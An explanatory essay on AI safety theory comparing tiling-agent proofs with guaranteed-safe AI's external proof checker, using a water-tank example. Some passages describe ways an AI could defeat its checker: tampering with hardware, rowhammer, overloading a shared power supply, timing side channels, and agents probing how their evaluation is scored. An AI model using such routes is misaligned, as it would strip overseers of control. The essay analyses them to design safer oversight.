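| Fine-Grained Fairness | Making a change is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it and then taking the fixed action anyway. |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the action it judges best in the other situation also belongs to the best pair of actions for the two situations together. |
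| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will take whichever action has the highest expected utility, though it needn't know which one that is. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent values "whichever later action comes out best" at least as highly as it would value that action if somebody named it. |

Suppose the agent considers a change that would force it to take action *x* later. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the change is worth the same as pretending to make it and then taking *x*. That can't be worth more than the best pair of actions, one for now and one for later. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best action now followed by "whichever later action comes out best". The two remaining assumptions imply that the agent will take that later action if it doesn't change itself, so it gains nothing by making the change.

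The agent in this theorem doesn't have to know its later actions, which is what Vingean reflection requires. But the last assumption in the table comes close to requiring that knowledge, and Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. Suppose the best move in some later position would give a player a 90 percent chance of winning. Before studying the position, the player might reasonably expect only a 60 percent chance from whatever move it chooses. If somebody offers to fix the best move in advance, and the player can see that the move is worth 90 percent, it will prefer this modification to relying on its own later judgment. The assumption excludes such cases by requiring the player to expect at least 90 percent from the start. A realistic agent with limited computing power will often fail to meet this requirement.

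### What remains a sketch

Demski and colleagues call their results "mathematical sketches" and list several gaps. The proofs use expectations about the agent's own expectations, so they need something like Christiano's reflection principle, but nobody can run Christiano's system in practice. Logical induction can run, but its earliest beliefs can be almost anything, and a UDT agent acts on what it would have wanted at the very beginning. A logical inductor also assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements at a time. A full description of what it might believe tomorrow is much longer than any of these statements, so it assigns no probabilities to the possibilities that UDT needs to weigh. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for such long statements. Demski and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that these rules and a few more would allow a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 with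 realistic limits on computation.

The authors expect to relax the limits on self-modification considerably, but not entirely. An agent that learns from experience can't learn whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

In January 2026, Demski's *understanding trust project update* described a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The first paper treated self-modifying actions as a separate class, with known effects that never fail. In the second, any action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, for example by jolting the hardware. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to the 2025 theorem, allows the agent to misjudge its later choice by some amount. The agent can then prefer a modification by at most that amount, and under further assumptions the average error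 shrinks to zero as the agent learns. Serious errors can still happen occasionally even as the average shrinks to zero, and an agent that modifies itself badly may not be able to try again.

### What this trust is worth to anyone else

In all of these results, the builder uses its own probabilities and utility function to decide whether a successor is good enough to trust. If the builder's goals are harmful, it will trust successors that pursue them well.

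Mistaken beliefs pass on in the same way. Suppose an AI that builds a successor to run the water tank believes that households never draw more than 4 litres a minute, when they can draw 6. It will approve a successor that adds 4 litres when the tank is at its minimum of 10. If households draw 6 that minute, the level falls to 8. The builder did not want to modify this successor, so by the 2025 definition it trusted the successor. The outside checker would have refused the inflow, because 10 + 4 is less than 16.

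Someone other than the builder would have had little chance of catching the mistake. A proof that the successor is safe would have to list "demand is at most 4 litres" among its assumptions, where an engineer could read it and object. A builder that only expects good results can report a high estimate, but nobody can check that estimate without examining the beliefs behind it, which may be impossible to read in a very capable AI. The proof-based workarounds are awkward, but an agent that uses them at least produces something others can check.

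Demski replies that safety can't rest on proof alone. In MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for a research mentoring program, Demski writes that proving absolute safety from no assumptions is impossible, and that researchers should keep track of their assumptions and connect them rigorously into an argument. A tiling theorem is meant to be part of such an argument. Before the first agent starts, people would check its design, including its goals, and the theorem's assumptions. They would do this once, and the theorem would give them reason to think that later versions won't remove what they approved.

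Demski and colleagues also want to apply this approach to trust between people and AI. When a human is the one trusting an AI, the question is whether people would have reason to wish they had built it differently. They also want to know whether an AI would trust people enough to let them correct it or shut it down. The theorems don't yet answer either question, because they cover an idealized agent deciding whether to change itself, and people don't follow UDT. The 2025 paper acknowledges that tiling theorems are still far from offering much practical advice.

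## The fifth view: checking is the easy part, and deciding what to prove is the hard part

Many critics of guaranteed-safe AI accept that a simple program can check a proof, but they doubt that people can write a statement about the real world that is worth proving. Somebody has to define what counts as safe and describe how the world works. If either the definition or the description is wrong, people can get hurt even if the proof is valid.

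*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) starts from existing technology. DNA synthesizers don't come with a proof that nobody can use them to make smallpox, and drones don't come with a proof that they can't crash. Such proofs would be worth a lot of money, so if they were at all practical, we should be able to name several.

The closest case Dickson discusses is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. They proved nothing about the descent or the effects of a defective transistor. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would only cut the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

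In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a software-testing tool with about a million users, describes the problem as three gaps. The first is between the properties people want, such as "nobody gets hurt", and the specification meant to ensure them. The second is between the specification and the program meant to meet it, and the third is between the program and the real world it runs in. A proof about the program closes only the second gap. A world model is meant to close the third, but somebody then has to show that the model matches the world, so Hatfield-Dodds thinks the problem has only "moved". Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

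### Which theorem would help?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the tiling-agents paper, would turn to theorem proving at once if somebody could name the right theorem. In remarks collected in *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, he imagines aliens who will trade a safe superintelligence for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. In that case, an AI that only searched for proofs might be enough. Yudkowsky thinks such an AI would probably be much easier to build than one that pursues goals in the world, though he wouldn't know how to build even the proof-searching AI safely.

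Without the aliens, people need a theorem that is useful in itself. One of Yudkowsky's test cases is to have an AI put two strawberries, identical down to the cell, on a plate without destroying the world. To state this as a theorem, somebody would have to define "destroying the world" and describe what each possible action leads to. Nearly all the difficulty is in producing a complete list of actions and their values. Given that list, a programmer could easily write a program that picks the best action and prove that it does.

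In May 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) cites the result as a reason to have AI write its arguments in a language such as Lean, which would leave people with one job, "checking that the formal statement is the theorem we meant." Mathematicians can usually do that job because they have already agreed on what the conjecture means. In AI safety, people haven't yet agreed on an informal statement to compare the formal one with.

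A commenter on *Why Theorems?*, an online defense of proving theorems about AI, expects that finding the right theorem will be harder than proving it. Very strong evidence for the right statement would be more useful than a proof of the wrong one. For example, the commenter would be comfortable switching on an AI that was safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), even without a proof.

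### "Harm" has no agreed formal definition

Dalrymple and colleagues raise this problem themselves. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the person who receives it and what happens to them afterwards, and in borderline cases people disagree about whether anyone was harmed. The rule could instead forbid advice that the AI believes is harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs. Dickson gives misinformation as another example. A genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context, so a rule against false statements would miss it.

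People often replace a vague idea with something they can measure. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. So in a safety specification, a measurable substitute for "harm" may agree with people's judgment in ordinary situations and then fail when a capable AI searches through unusual ones.

Suppose the owners of the water tank want households to have enough clean water, but their specification requires only that the tank hold between 10 and 90 litres. This rule works with a human operator, who would use only the clean well. The owners then put an AI in charge and ask it to cut costs, and it finds a second well that is cheaper but contaminated. Every inflow still passes the checker's test, and the proof that the level stays within its limits is still correct, but the households get sick. The owners could have added a rule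 about the second well if they had thought of it. An AI that searches more thoroughly than they do will find more of the options they overlooked.

This can happen even though the AI has no reason to push the water level to an extreme. Once it fully satisfies the specification, it will still cut costs in whatever ways the specification allows.

People could also try to have a machine learn the definition from examples of human judgment. But Dalrymple and colleagues report that most kinds of data, no matter how much is collected, fit many different definitions equally well. People also usually can't read the learned definition, so they can't audit it.

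Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that nobody needs a general definition of harm. Engineers can list the states that a particular system must not enter, and specify separately what it should achieve. The 2024 paper's examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time.

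A whole system can also be easier to specify than its parts. Nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so nobody can prove that a car's vision software always recognizes one. Engineers can still define a collision in terms of positions and speeds, and require the car as a whole to avoid collisions.

Ammann adds that the AI's own plan doesn't need to be provably safe forever. A checker can test whether a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety after the next step or two. In the water tank, the rule of topping up to 16 litres is such a backup. Narrower AI systems can also help people find mistakes in a specification, for instance by producing cases where two drafts give different results.

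This reply works well for the tank. "Use only the clean well" is as easy to state as the limits on the water level, and the owners might have thought to add it if an AI had shown them odd cases. But a list of forbidden states protects people only from the harms on the list, and Ammann accepts this limit. Guaranteed-safe AI is not an attempt to specify human values, and Ammann doesn't recommend it for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. The approach therefore leaves out one of the main ways people use powerful AI.

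In the discussion under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when discussing whether the approach is feasible, but about the need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI when discussing why it matters. Hatfield-Dodds acknowledged that these were often different advocates. Another commenter asked what share of economically valuable work the approach could cover. Ammann's examples are electrical grids, supply chains and research processes, but the post gives no estimate.

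### No model of people or biology is accurate enough

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that people can precisely model "physical, digital, and social systems" in formal terms. Dickson tests this claim on viruses. To predict exactly what a new virus would do to a person, scientists would have to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes of simulated time for a single, unusually simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells.

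A simulation also needs data about its starting conditions. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds thinks proving DNA safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

One reader of Dickson's essay called this a straw man, saying the proposal was to ask narrower questions about what a synthesizer can make. Omohundro, replying to Hatfield-Dodds, describes one such plan, in which a biosafety board approves a list of sequences and the synthesizer makes only those. The checker only has to compare a sequence's letters with those on the list, and the proof is about the machine rather than biology.

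But Dickson's harder task also appears in the 2024 paper. One of the paper's examples is an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit, based on a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Omohundro's list avoids this problem by leaving the biology to the board. That would work, but an AI that designed a new medicine would have to wait for the board's approval, just as a person would.

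Ammann defends the harder task by arguing that a model can use ranges instead of exact values, as the tank model does for household demand. Ammann applies the same argument to Dickson's point about starting data, since the model needs only limits on the starting conditions. The tank's engineers, for example, need to know the water level but not the position of every molecule.

Ammann applies this to viruses. A virus has to get into a cell to infect someone. Scientists could pair each protein that the virus's genes code for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the two could let the virus in. Each model would cover only a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometers in radius. If no pair could let the virus in, it can't infect people. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann proposes that scientists then prepare an antibody against each dangerous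 protein, and that synthesizers refuse to make sequences for which no antibody could work. Ammann says all this is beyond current abilities.

The proposal replaces a simulation of trillions of cells with a long list of much smaller ones, which is a large improvement. But each small model must never miss a way into a cell, and an ordinary model of how proteins bind wouldn't guarantee that, even if it were nearly always right. The test also covers only one kind of harm. Dickson had pointed out that someone could use CRISPR, a gene-editing method, to insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells, and a virus that can't infect people could still destroy a crop.

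Human behavior is harder to bound than biology. One reader asked Ammann how anyone could construct a set of possible behaviors that safely covers human psychology. Another suggested assuming that no message below a certain number of bits can manipulate a person, and never letting the AI send more than that, but admitted that nobody knows a safe number and that an AI could also send information in other ways, such as by answering some questions faster than others.

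Ammann says the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individuals do, unless their differences average out. For example, a power company can bound the total demand from a million homes without knowing much about any of them, if people act roughly independently. But if the AI changes the price of electricity and everyone responds at once, the differences no longer average out, and past demand may be a poor guide to future demand.

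Dickson expected AI's help in building better models to come too late. Human experts had already spent millions of hours on physics and biology without getting close to the models required, so Dickson doubted that AI at the level of a human expert would change much soon. AI has improved quickly since 2024, so its lack of skill is now a weaker reason for doubt. But some of the missing knowledge has to come from experiments and measurements, which take time. Ammann expects AI to speed up the modeling but wants human experts to write and audit the models with its help, because an AI that wrote them alone could introduce its own mistakes or aims. The experts would still have to understand whatever the AI suggested.

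Proponents reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions. This is true of testing, since testers assume that the future will resemble their tests, but it doesn't show that the assumptions behind a particular proof are good enough. A proof covers every case in its model, including rare ones that a tester would never try, but nothing outside it. A road test takes place on a real road, with features that nobody thought to model. The two methods miss different things, so it makes sense to use both.

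Hatfield-Dodds likes the plan to monitor a system while it runs, but thinks monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. This is only partly right, because the guarantee was always conditional on the model, though people who hear the word "guaranteed" may not realize that. In the same discussion, someone who works on guaranteed-safe AI described it as one imperfect layer of protection among several, and said that if others agreed, the name was a misnomer.

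### A proof about a program does not cover the machine or the people around it

*Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example of a proof that fails on real hardware. Suppose three memory cells sit side by side in a computer, and somebody proves from the circuit diagram, assuming ideal transistors, that a program can't change the middle one. In a "rowhammer" attack, the program rapidly changes the cells on either side, which disturbs the middle cell electrically and changes its contents even though the program never writes to it.

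They object to building a superintelligence now because they expect it to end in disaster, not because nobody has ruled out a small risk. They approve of society taking justified risks, and they don't ask for a proof that a superintelligence would be safe, which they think is probably impossible even in principle.

Dickson asks how anyone would know that the machine they are using is the one the proof describes. A laboratory that buys a certified DNA synthesizer can't easily tell whether its circuits match the design, or whether someone has added a backdoor. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't see the machine. Dickson concludes that people would need continuous physical inspections, with access to the hardware and the source code. AI companies would probably refuse, and the access would create new security risks.

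The checker is a physical machine too, so an AI that could tamper with it would not need a valid proof. Some AI agents have already tried to learn how their evaluation was scored, as METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in August 2026.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware. Their answer, taken from Tegmark and Omohundro, is to start with simple components such as sensors, memory and processors. Each would come with a proof, based on physics, that it does its job and reveals any failure or tampering. For instance, a chip could erase its secret cryptographic keys when someone tried to open it, so that it could no longer identify itself as the certified device. Engineers would then build larger systems from these components.

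Ammann would use such keys to show that a certificate belongs to a particular machine. Omohundro adds that the proof should depend on what access an attacker has. Proofs about the software are enough if the attacker can reach the system only through its digital connections, but if the attacker can touch the device, engineers need a physical model of it, which goes beyond common practice today.

With keys of this kind, a laboratory could largely answer Dickson's question about which machine is which by checking a digital signature, without taking anything apart. But the signature shows only that the device holds the right key. The laboratory still has to trust the manufacturer that put the key there and the sensor meant to detect tampering. Ammann agrees that the hardware must be trustworthy.

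Rowhammer is more of a problem for this reply. Engineers can include it in their models now that they know about it. Before that, a model based on the circuit diagram ruled out something that could happen, and checking the proof could not have revealed this. A model derived from the laws of physics would in principle include the effect, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect such models to require an immense amount of computation. Ammann limits the approach to AI that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. An AI within this limit might still find an attack like rowhammer, which relies on a familiar kind of electrical interference that chip designers had not fully guarded against.

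Even with better chips, people can still make a system unsafe. The biosafety board could approve a dangerous sequence by mistake, or an employee at the waterworks could connect the valve to a second, unchecked controller to save time. Engineers can list among a proof's assumptions that nobody does these things, so managers at least know what to prevent.

### A gate on one system does not bind the others

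The 2024 paper states that solving the technical problems is not enough unless people adopt the solutions worldwide. An AI company that skips the proofs can release its product sooner and let it do more. Hatfield-Dodds expects verified software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so some people will always have a reason to go without proofs.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people can keep AI as a mere tool. With a few lines of code, someone can turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what a robot should do next and having it answer in commands the robot can carry out.

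Omohundro replies that an AI without goals of its own could solve any problem people want solved, by taking a formal description of the problem and returning a solution with a proof. That addresses what people need, but it doesn't stop anyone from building the loop. He agrees that control is simpler if powerful AI needs enormous data centers, which governments can regulate. But he took results from early 2025 as a sign that even models small enough to run on a phone might be able to cause harm.

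Tegmark proposes making AGI illegal unless it comes with quantitative safety bounds, much as US law treats drugs. Ammann thinks that proofs could also make international agreements easier to keep. Suppose that two rival countries agree to limit the computing power used to train any one AI. Cryptographic methods would let each country prove that a particular data center had stayed within the limit, without revealing anything else about its work. This would be an advantage over test results, which are hard for a rival to trust without seeing much more. But a proof about one data center can't show that a country has no others, so inspectors would still have to look for them. Such a proof also does nothing about models that anyone can already download, which is partly why ARIA's programme moved away from gatekeepers for AI.

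The proponents' better reply is to put the gate on the equipment an attacker would need, such as the DNA synthesizer in Tegmark and Omohundro's terrorism scenario. Ammann similarly argues that if power grids, water supplies and the software they run on are hard to attack, uncontrolled AI can do less damage, even if nobody knows where it is running. Such gates don't require every AI developer to cooperate, but the equipment's owners have to replace or upgrade it, and Omohundro notes that current synthesizers let anybody make anything. An attacker can look for an old machine that still works, and an AI that gets its way by persuading people may not need any special equipment.

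## What moving the checker outside the agent changes

The tiling-agents researchers and the proponents of guaranteed-safe AI want a checker to approve different things, so they disagree less than they appear to. The first group spent years on the Löbian obstacle, while the second expects proof checking to work even though its plans offer no solution to that obstacle.

### The tiling agents already had a checker

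Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper already separates an untrusted proposer from a trusted checker, so that separation doesn't explain the difference. In the paper, a "suggester" may propose actions by any method, and a verifier allows an action only if it comes with a valid proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff even imagine people as the untrusted suggester, with a machine checking their proposals, which reverses the roles in guaranteed-safe AI.

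Fallenstein and Soares describe a version of this design in which the agent has a default action and departs from it only when the suggester supplies a valid proof. The default can be to do nothing, which is "at least unlikely to destroy the world." They borrow a phrase from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive." The default and the checker provide the "almost certainly not destructive" part. For the "probably beneficial" part, people pick a suggester that they hope will find something better than the default, without having to trust it.

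The water tank has the same parts: a default rule of topping up to 16 litres, a suggester, which is the AI that picks inflows, and a checker that tests an inequality. The designs differ in what the suggester may propose. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an action determines both what the agent does in the world and what program it runs next, so the suggester can propose replacing the whole agent, including the checker.

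Fallenstein and Soares argue that their agent never does worse than the default if everything proved in *T*, the agent's proof system, is true. This is because the agent takes either the default or an action that some proof in *T* shows to be at least as good. The argument relies on their belief that *T* is sound. The Löbian obstacle prevents the agent from approving a successor by the same argument.

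### Three demands that conflict

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff argue that the obstacle appears only when an agent must meet three demands at once. The agent must approve its successor without predicting the successor's exact actions. Its design must tile, meaning that each agent can approve another of the same kind. And the agent must judge a change to itself by the same rule as any other action in the world, a requirement they call the naturalistic principle.

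Dropping any one of these removes the obstacle. If an agent could work out everything its successor would do, it could check each action separately, but the successor would then be no smarter than the agent. If successors are allowed to use weaker proof systems, an agent can prove those systems sound, but the line of successors eventually ends.

To drop the naturalistic principle, the designers could give the agent a separate rule for changes to itself:

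*You may change your own program if the new program, like the old one, acts only on valid proofs in T that its actions are safe.*

The agent can follow this rule by reading the new program. The rule doesn't require it to show that the proofs in *T* are true. The designers believe *T* is sound, so they can conclude that every version will act safely. Such an agent could rewrite its memory and search methods a million times without running into Löb's theorem.

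Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rejected this solution because most of the world lies outside the agent, and the agent can use it to build other agents or to alter itself. Suppose the agent considers starting an exact copy of itself on another computer. This doesn't change its own program, so the ordinary rule applies and the agent has to prove that the copy will act safely, which it can't do without proving that *T* is sound. The agent would therefore be willing to turn itself into a program that it would refuse to start on another computer.

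A robot arm raises a worse problem, because the agent could use it to swap a chip in its own computer, which could count as either a change to its program or an ordinary movement of the arm. If the designers treat it as a movement, and the agent's description of the world leaves out its own computer, the agent might prove the movement harmless even though it disables the checker. The designers could extend the separate rule to every agent that the first one builds or alters by any means, but they would then need a definition of "agent" that works for machines nobody has thought of yet.

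Fallenstein and Soares therefore kept the naturalistic principle. Their model also includes a probability that the boundary between the agent and its surroundings will break down, after which the agent's program no longer determines its actions.

### Which demands guaranteed-safe AI drops

Guaranteed-safe AI still doesn't require anyone to predict what the AI will propose. It doesn't require tiling, because people install the checker and decide when to replace it, so the checker never has to approve another checker like itself.

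Moving the checker outside the agent also drops the naturalistic principle for the checker. People can judge changes to the checker on any grounds they like, while the AI needs a proof for everything else it does. This is close to the separate rule that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rejected, except that people apply it instead of the agent.

Their objection still matters, though. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every future effect that matters to the safety specification, so if an AI's proposal would start another agent, the proof has to cover whatever that agent does. Whether this brings back the Löbian obstacle depends on the new agent, and in particular on whether it will act on proofs that nobody has checked yet. Three versions of the water tank show the difference. In each, the AI that proposes inflows offers to hand its job to a new planner.

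### A planner with its own certificate

The tank must hold between 10 and 90 litres. The checker accepts an inflow *u* at level *L* if *L* + *u* is between 16 and 92. Suppose the new planner will control the valve directly, with no checker in between, and follows this rule:

*If electricity is cheap and the tank holds at most 80 litres, add 8 litres. Otherwise add just enough to reach 16 litres, or nothing if the tank already holds that much.*

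The AI supplies a two-case proof that the rule always passes the checker's test. When the planner adds 8 litres, the tank held between 10 and 80 litres, so *L* + *u* is between 18 and 88. Otherwise, *L* + *u* is between 16 and 90. Both ranges lie between 16 and 92.

Nobody can predict tomorrow's inflows because nobody knows tomorrow's electricity prices, but the proof covers all possible inflows. The proof also contains no claim about what any proof system can prove. The planner compares a price and a water level with fixed numbers and never looks for proofs, so the old checker can approve the planner without assuming anything about proofs the checker hasn't seen. Steinhardt had successors like this planner in mind.

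A neural network would be harder to certify, but the AI could surround it with a few lines of code that test each inflow and use the default rule if the test fails. The proof then only has to cover those lines. The owners could retrain the network every night without a new certificate, as long as the network can't change the code around it.

### A planner that still has to pass the old checker

The owners could also leave the old checker between the new planner and the valve. The planner can then be of any kind, including a network too large for anyone to analyze or even a system that reasons from contradictory axioms. If the tank contains 88 litres, such a planner might "prove" that adding 10 more is safe. The checker adds the numbers, gets 98, and rejects the action.

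The old checker doesn't need to approve this planner, because the proof about the tank holds however the inflows are chosen. The owners could replace the planner a million times and the proof would still hold, so nobody has to trust the millionth planner. Fallenstein argued that people could trust the millionth AI in a line only through a general argument about how each AI builds the next, but was concerned with AIs that act directly on the world.

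This protects the owners from a flood or an empty tank, but it doesn't ensure that the planner is useful. If the planner's suggestions always fail or arrive too late, the default rule applies and the tank stays close to its minimum.

### A planner with its own checker in another town

Suppose the AI offers to run the water supply of the next town, where the old checker can't monitor the valves. The town has many reservoirs that feed one another, and no simple inequality shows whether opening a valve is safe. The new planner therefore comes with its own checker, which allows an action only with a proof of safety in some proof system *S*.

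The old checker sees just one proposal, "start this planner". Suppose its owners have given it a model of the next town, and it accepts proofs in *T*. A proof that the proposal is safe would normally have to establish this:

*For every valve setting v: if S contains a proof that v is safe, then v is safe.*

This states that *S* is sound for claims about safety, and neither of the other two planners needed anything like it. If *S* is the same system as *T*, this is the kind of statement that stopped the builder in the register example. In that case, even a cleverer AI can't give the old checker a valid proof of it, because no such proof exists as long as *T* is consistent and can prove that some setting is unsafe, such as one that drains a reservoir.

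Giving the new checker a weaker system can solve the problem. Let *T* be ordinary set theory and *S* be Peano arithmetic. Set theory can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves about whole numbers is true. If the engineers measure water in whole millilitres and time in whole seconds, they can probably model the town in whole numbers. The old checker could then accept the new planner, because *T* can prove *S* sound for every claim the new checker will act on.

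The new planner can't take actions that are provably safe in *T* but not in *S*. For a single new town, this restriction probably doesn't matter. Peano arithmetic can't prove that the player always wins the hydra game, for example, but the safety of a waterworks probably doesn't depend on that result.

It starts to matter if the planner in the second town may start another in a third town, and so on without limit, because each new checker would have to use a weaker system than the last. People would then be asking for tiling again. Fallenstein and Kumar's method is meant for such cases, but they had not tried it on an actual self-updating program.

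The owners have an easier option that isn't open to the AI. They can send a technician to install a copy of the old checker in the next town. They already rely on *T* at home, so they only have to make sure that the copy accepts the same proofs as the original and has a correct model of the new town. The new planner then has to pass a checker that people trust, and nobody has to prove that *T* is sound. The AI can't expand faster than people install checkers, which some people would see as an advantage.

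People can also prevent the problem by limiting what the AI can output. The tank's AI sends a number from 0 to 10, none of which can start a planner in another town. An AI that writes software has no such limit. Someone might ask it for an operating-system kernel that accepts small programs with proofs attached, like the one Necula and Lee built. To show that this kernel is safe, the AI has to prove that the kernel's proof system is sound. Here too, a weaker proof system will often be enough for the kernel, because the programs' proofs mostly concern simple arithmetic on memory addresses.

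### "Here is a proof" and "a proof exists"

The planner in the next town causes trouble because it will act on proofs that the old checker hasn't read. The same trouble arises even when the proof already exists. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* (Fallenstein, 2013) describes an AI that reasons in Peano arithmetic and finds a separate theorem-proving machine that uses the same system and displays each statement once it has proved it. The AI has established that the machine works correctly, so when a useful lemma appears, the AI knows that a proof exists. But by Löb's theorem, it can't in general conclude that the lemma is true. If the machine also printed the proof, the AI could check it and use the lemma.

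The same difficulty arises when an agent has a theorem in its own notebook but no longer has the proof, because it knows only that it once had a proof.

The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested changing the rule so that an agent may act if it has proved that the action is safe, or that this is provable, or that it is provable that this is provable, and so on. Suppose the display shows a lemma *A*, and the agent can prove that if *A* is true, then opening a valve is safe. The agent can prove that *A* is provable, because the machine works correctly. It can also prove that "if *A*, then opening the valve is safe" is provable. It can therefore prove that "opening the valve is safe" is provable, so it may open the valve under Weaver's rule.

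If Peano arithmetic is sound, the agent could also have justified directly any action the rule allows, because the proof exists. The rule only saves the agent from having to find it. The rule lets the agent open the valve without concluding that doing so is safe. Its designers believe that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true, and they put that belief in the rule for acting instead of in the agent's axioms.

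Weaver's rule fails if the other machine uses it too. The machine might then display *A* after proving only that *A* is provable, or that it is provable that *A* is provable. An agent that sees *A* knows there is some number of these layers of provability but not how many, and the rule requires a proof for a specific number. If the machine also displays the number, the agent can act.

Fallenstein thought the agent was right to insist on the number. In Fallenstein's example, a student believes a theorem because her thesis advisor told her it was true. The advisor heard it from her own advisor, and so on through an endless line of advisors, each of whom had checked that her own advisor reasoned correctly. Nobody in the line ever proved the theorem. The number rules out such an endless line. If one machine displays *A* with the number 1,584, a machine that relies on it has to display at least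 1,585. Following the numbers back therefore leads to a machine that found a proof of *A* itself.

*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* applies this to imitation. An agent that watches an exact copy of itself choose an action can't tell how many layers the copy relied on, so even Weaver's rule doesn't let it save time by copying that action. The rule doesn't help an agent approve a successor either.

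An outside checker avoids these difficulties because it requires a proof with every proposed action. The AI that makes the proposals can copy actions from a neighbor or take theorems from an old notebook, since it doesn't have to justify where its ideas come from. A reader of the workshop summary wanted a guarantee that, for every decision, some version of the agent had done the checking instead of leaving it to another. An outside checker does that checking for every decision.

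A full proof is also as easy to check after passing through 1,585 machines as when it was new, but a report that a proof exists becomes less reliable each time it is passed on. A reader of Fallenstein's article suggested assigning probabilities to such reports, so that longer chains would be weaker. If each of 1,585 links is 99.9 percent reliable, the chance that all of them are sound is only about 20 percent.

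People will still want shortcuts, because rechecking every proof takes time. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that an operating system could keep a record of the proofs it has checked, so that it checks each program only once. An agent that acted only on proofs in *T* couldn't use this record, but the operating system can, because its designers programmed it to run any program whose proof is in the record. The designers are relying on their own belief that the earlier check was correct.

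With a record like this, the notebook problem becomes a matter of computer security. Another reader of Fallenstein's article asked what would stop someone from building an AI with the right source code and putting "2 + 2 = 5 is true" in its memory. Likewise, someone who can add an entry to the operating system's list doesn't need a proof. The list therefore has to be as well protected as the checker, or the system has to keep the proofs so that anyone with doubts can recheck them.

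### Who believes that the proofs are true

Somebody still has to believe, without a proof in *T*, that *T* is sound. In the tiling-agents work, the agent needs this belief to approve its successor. In guaranteed-safe AI, the checker's owners hold the belief instead, for reasons such as *T*'s long use.

An agent that reasons with probabilities, like those Demski and colleagues study, could hold the belief on similar grounds. But the belief is easier to examine when people hold it, because they can publish the axioms and their reasons for trusting them.

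The owners can also rely on fewer axioms. If every safety proof for the tank uses only simple arithmetic, they can use a checker that accepts nothing stronger. A contradiction elsewhere in set theory would then not affect the tank's safety.

They can even let an AI help to improve the checker. Suppose it writes a faster one and supplies a proof in *T* of this statement:

*For every claim c: if the new checker accepts a proof of c, then T contains a proof of c.*

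The AI can prove this from the code without proving that *T* is sound, because it concerns only what the new program accepts. The owners already believe that *T* is sound, so they can switch to the new checker without assuming anything new. The AI could keep proposing axioms that *T* can't prove indefinitely, but people would have to decide whether to believe each one.

### What people gain by owning the checker

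Because the checker stays the same, people can put a lot of effort into getting it right. A few hundred lines of code that several teams have studied can check proposals from this year's AI and from a far more capable one ten years from now. In a tiling agent, each generation may rewrite the checker, so later versions may have little in common with the first one, which people inspected.

Because the owners control the checker, the AI's goals also don't affect the test, as they do when a tiling agent judges its successor. The tank's checker applies the owners' limits to every proposer, and Dalrymple and colleagues' framework makes no assumption about how the AI was built. The owners can also tighten the limits without the AI's agreement.

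Other people can check the results as well. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is an AI that translates software from C, an older programming language in which memory errors are common, into Rust, which prevents many of them. The AI supplies a proof that the new program does the same job as the old one and lacks certain kinds of security flaw. The world model can be small because it only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. A customer or regulator could run their own checker on the proof, without access to the AI that wrote the translation.

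A tiling agent could publish its proofs too, so this advantage comes mostly from having certificates at all. But outsiders might not find a mistake in a tiling agent's proof until after the agent had acted. If people own the checker, they can hold a proposal back until others have examined it, as long as the decision isn't urgent. The tank's owners have only a minute for each inflow, but they could easily wait a month before approving a new planner.

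In return, people have to keep the checker and everything it depends on out of the AI's reach. Suppose the pump and the checker's computer share a power supply, and a certain pattern of inflows overloads it and shuts the checker down. Each inflow still passes the test, because the world model covers only water. But the proof that the tank stays within its limits depends on the checker continuing to run. The AI's ordinary actions can affect the checker even if only people are allowed to change it, so the engineers have to include the checker and its power supply in the world model. This part of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's objection still applies when people own the checker.

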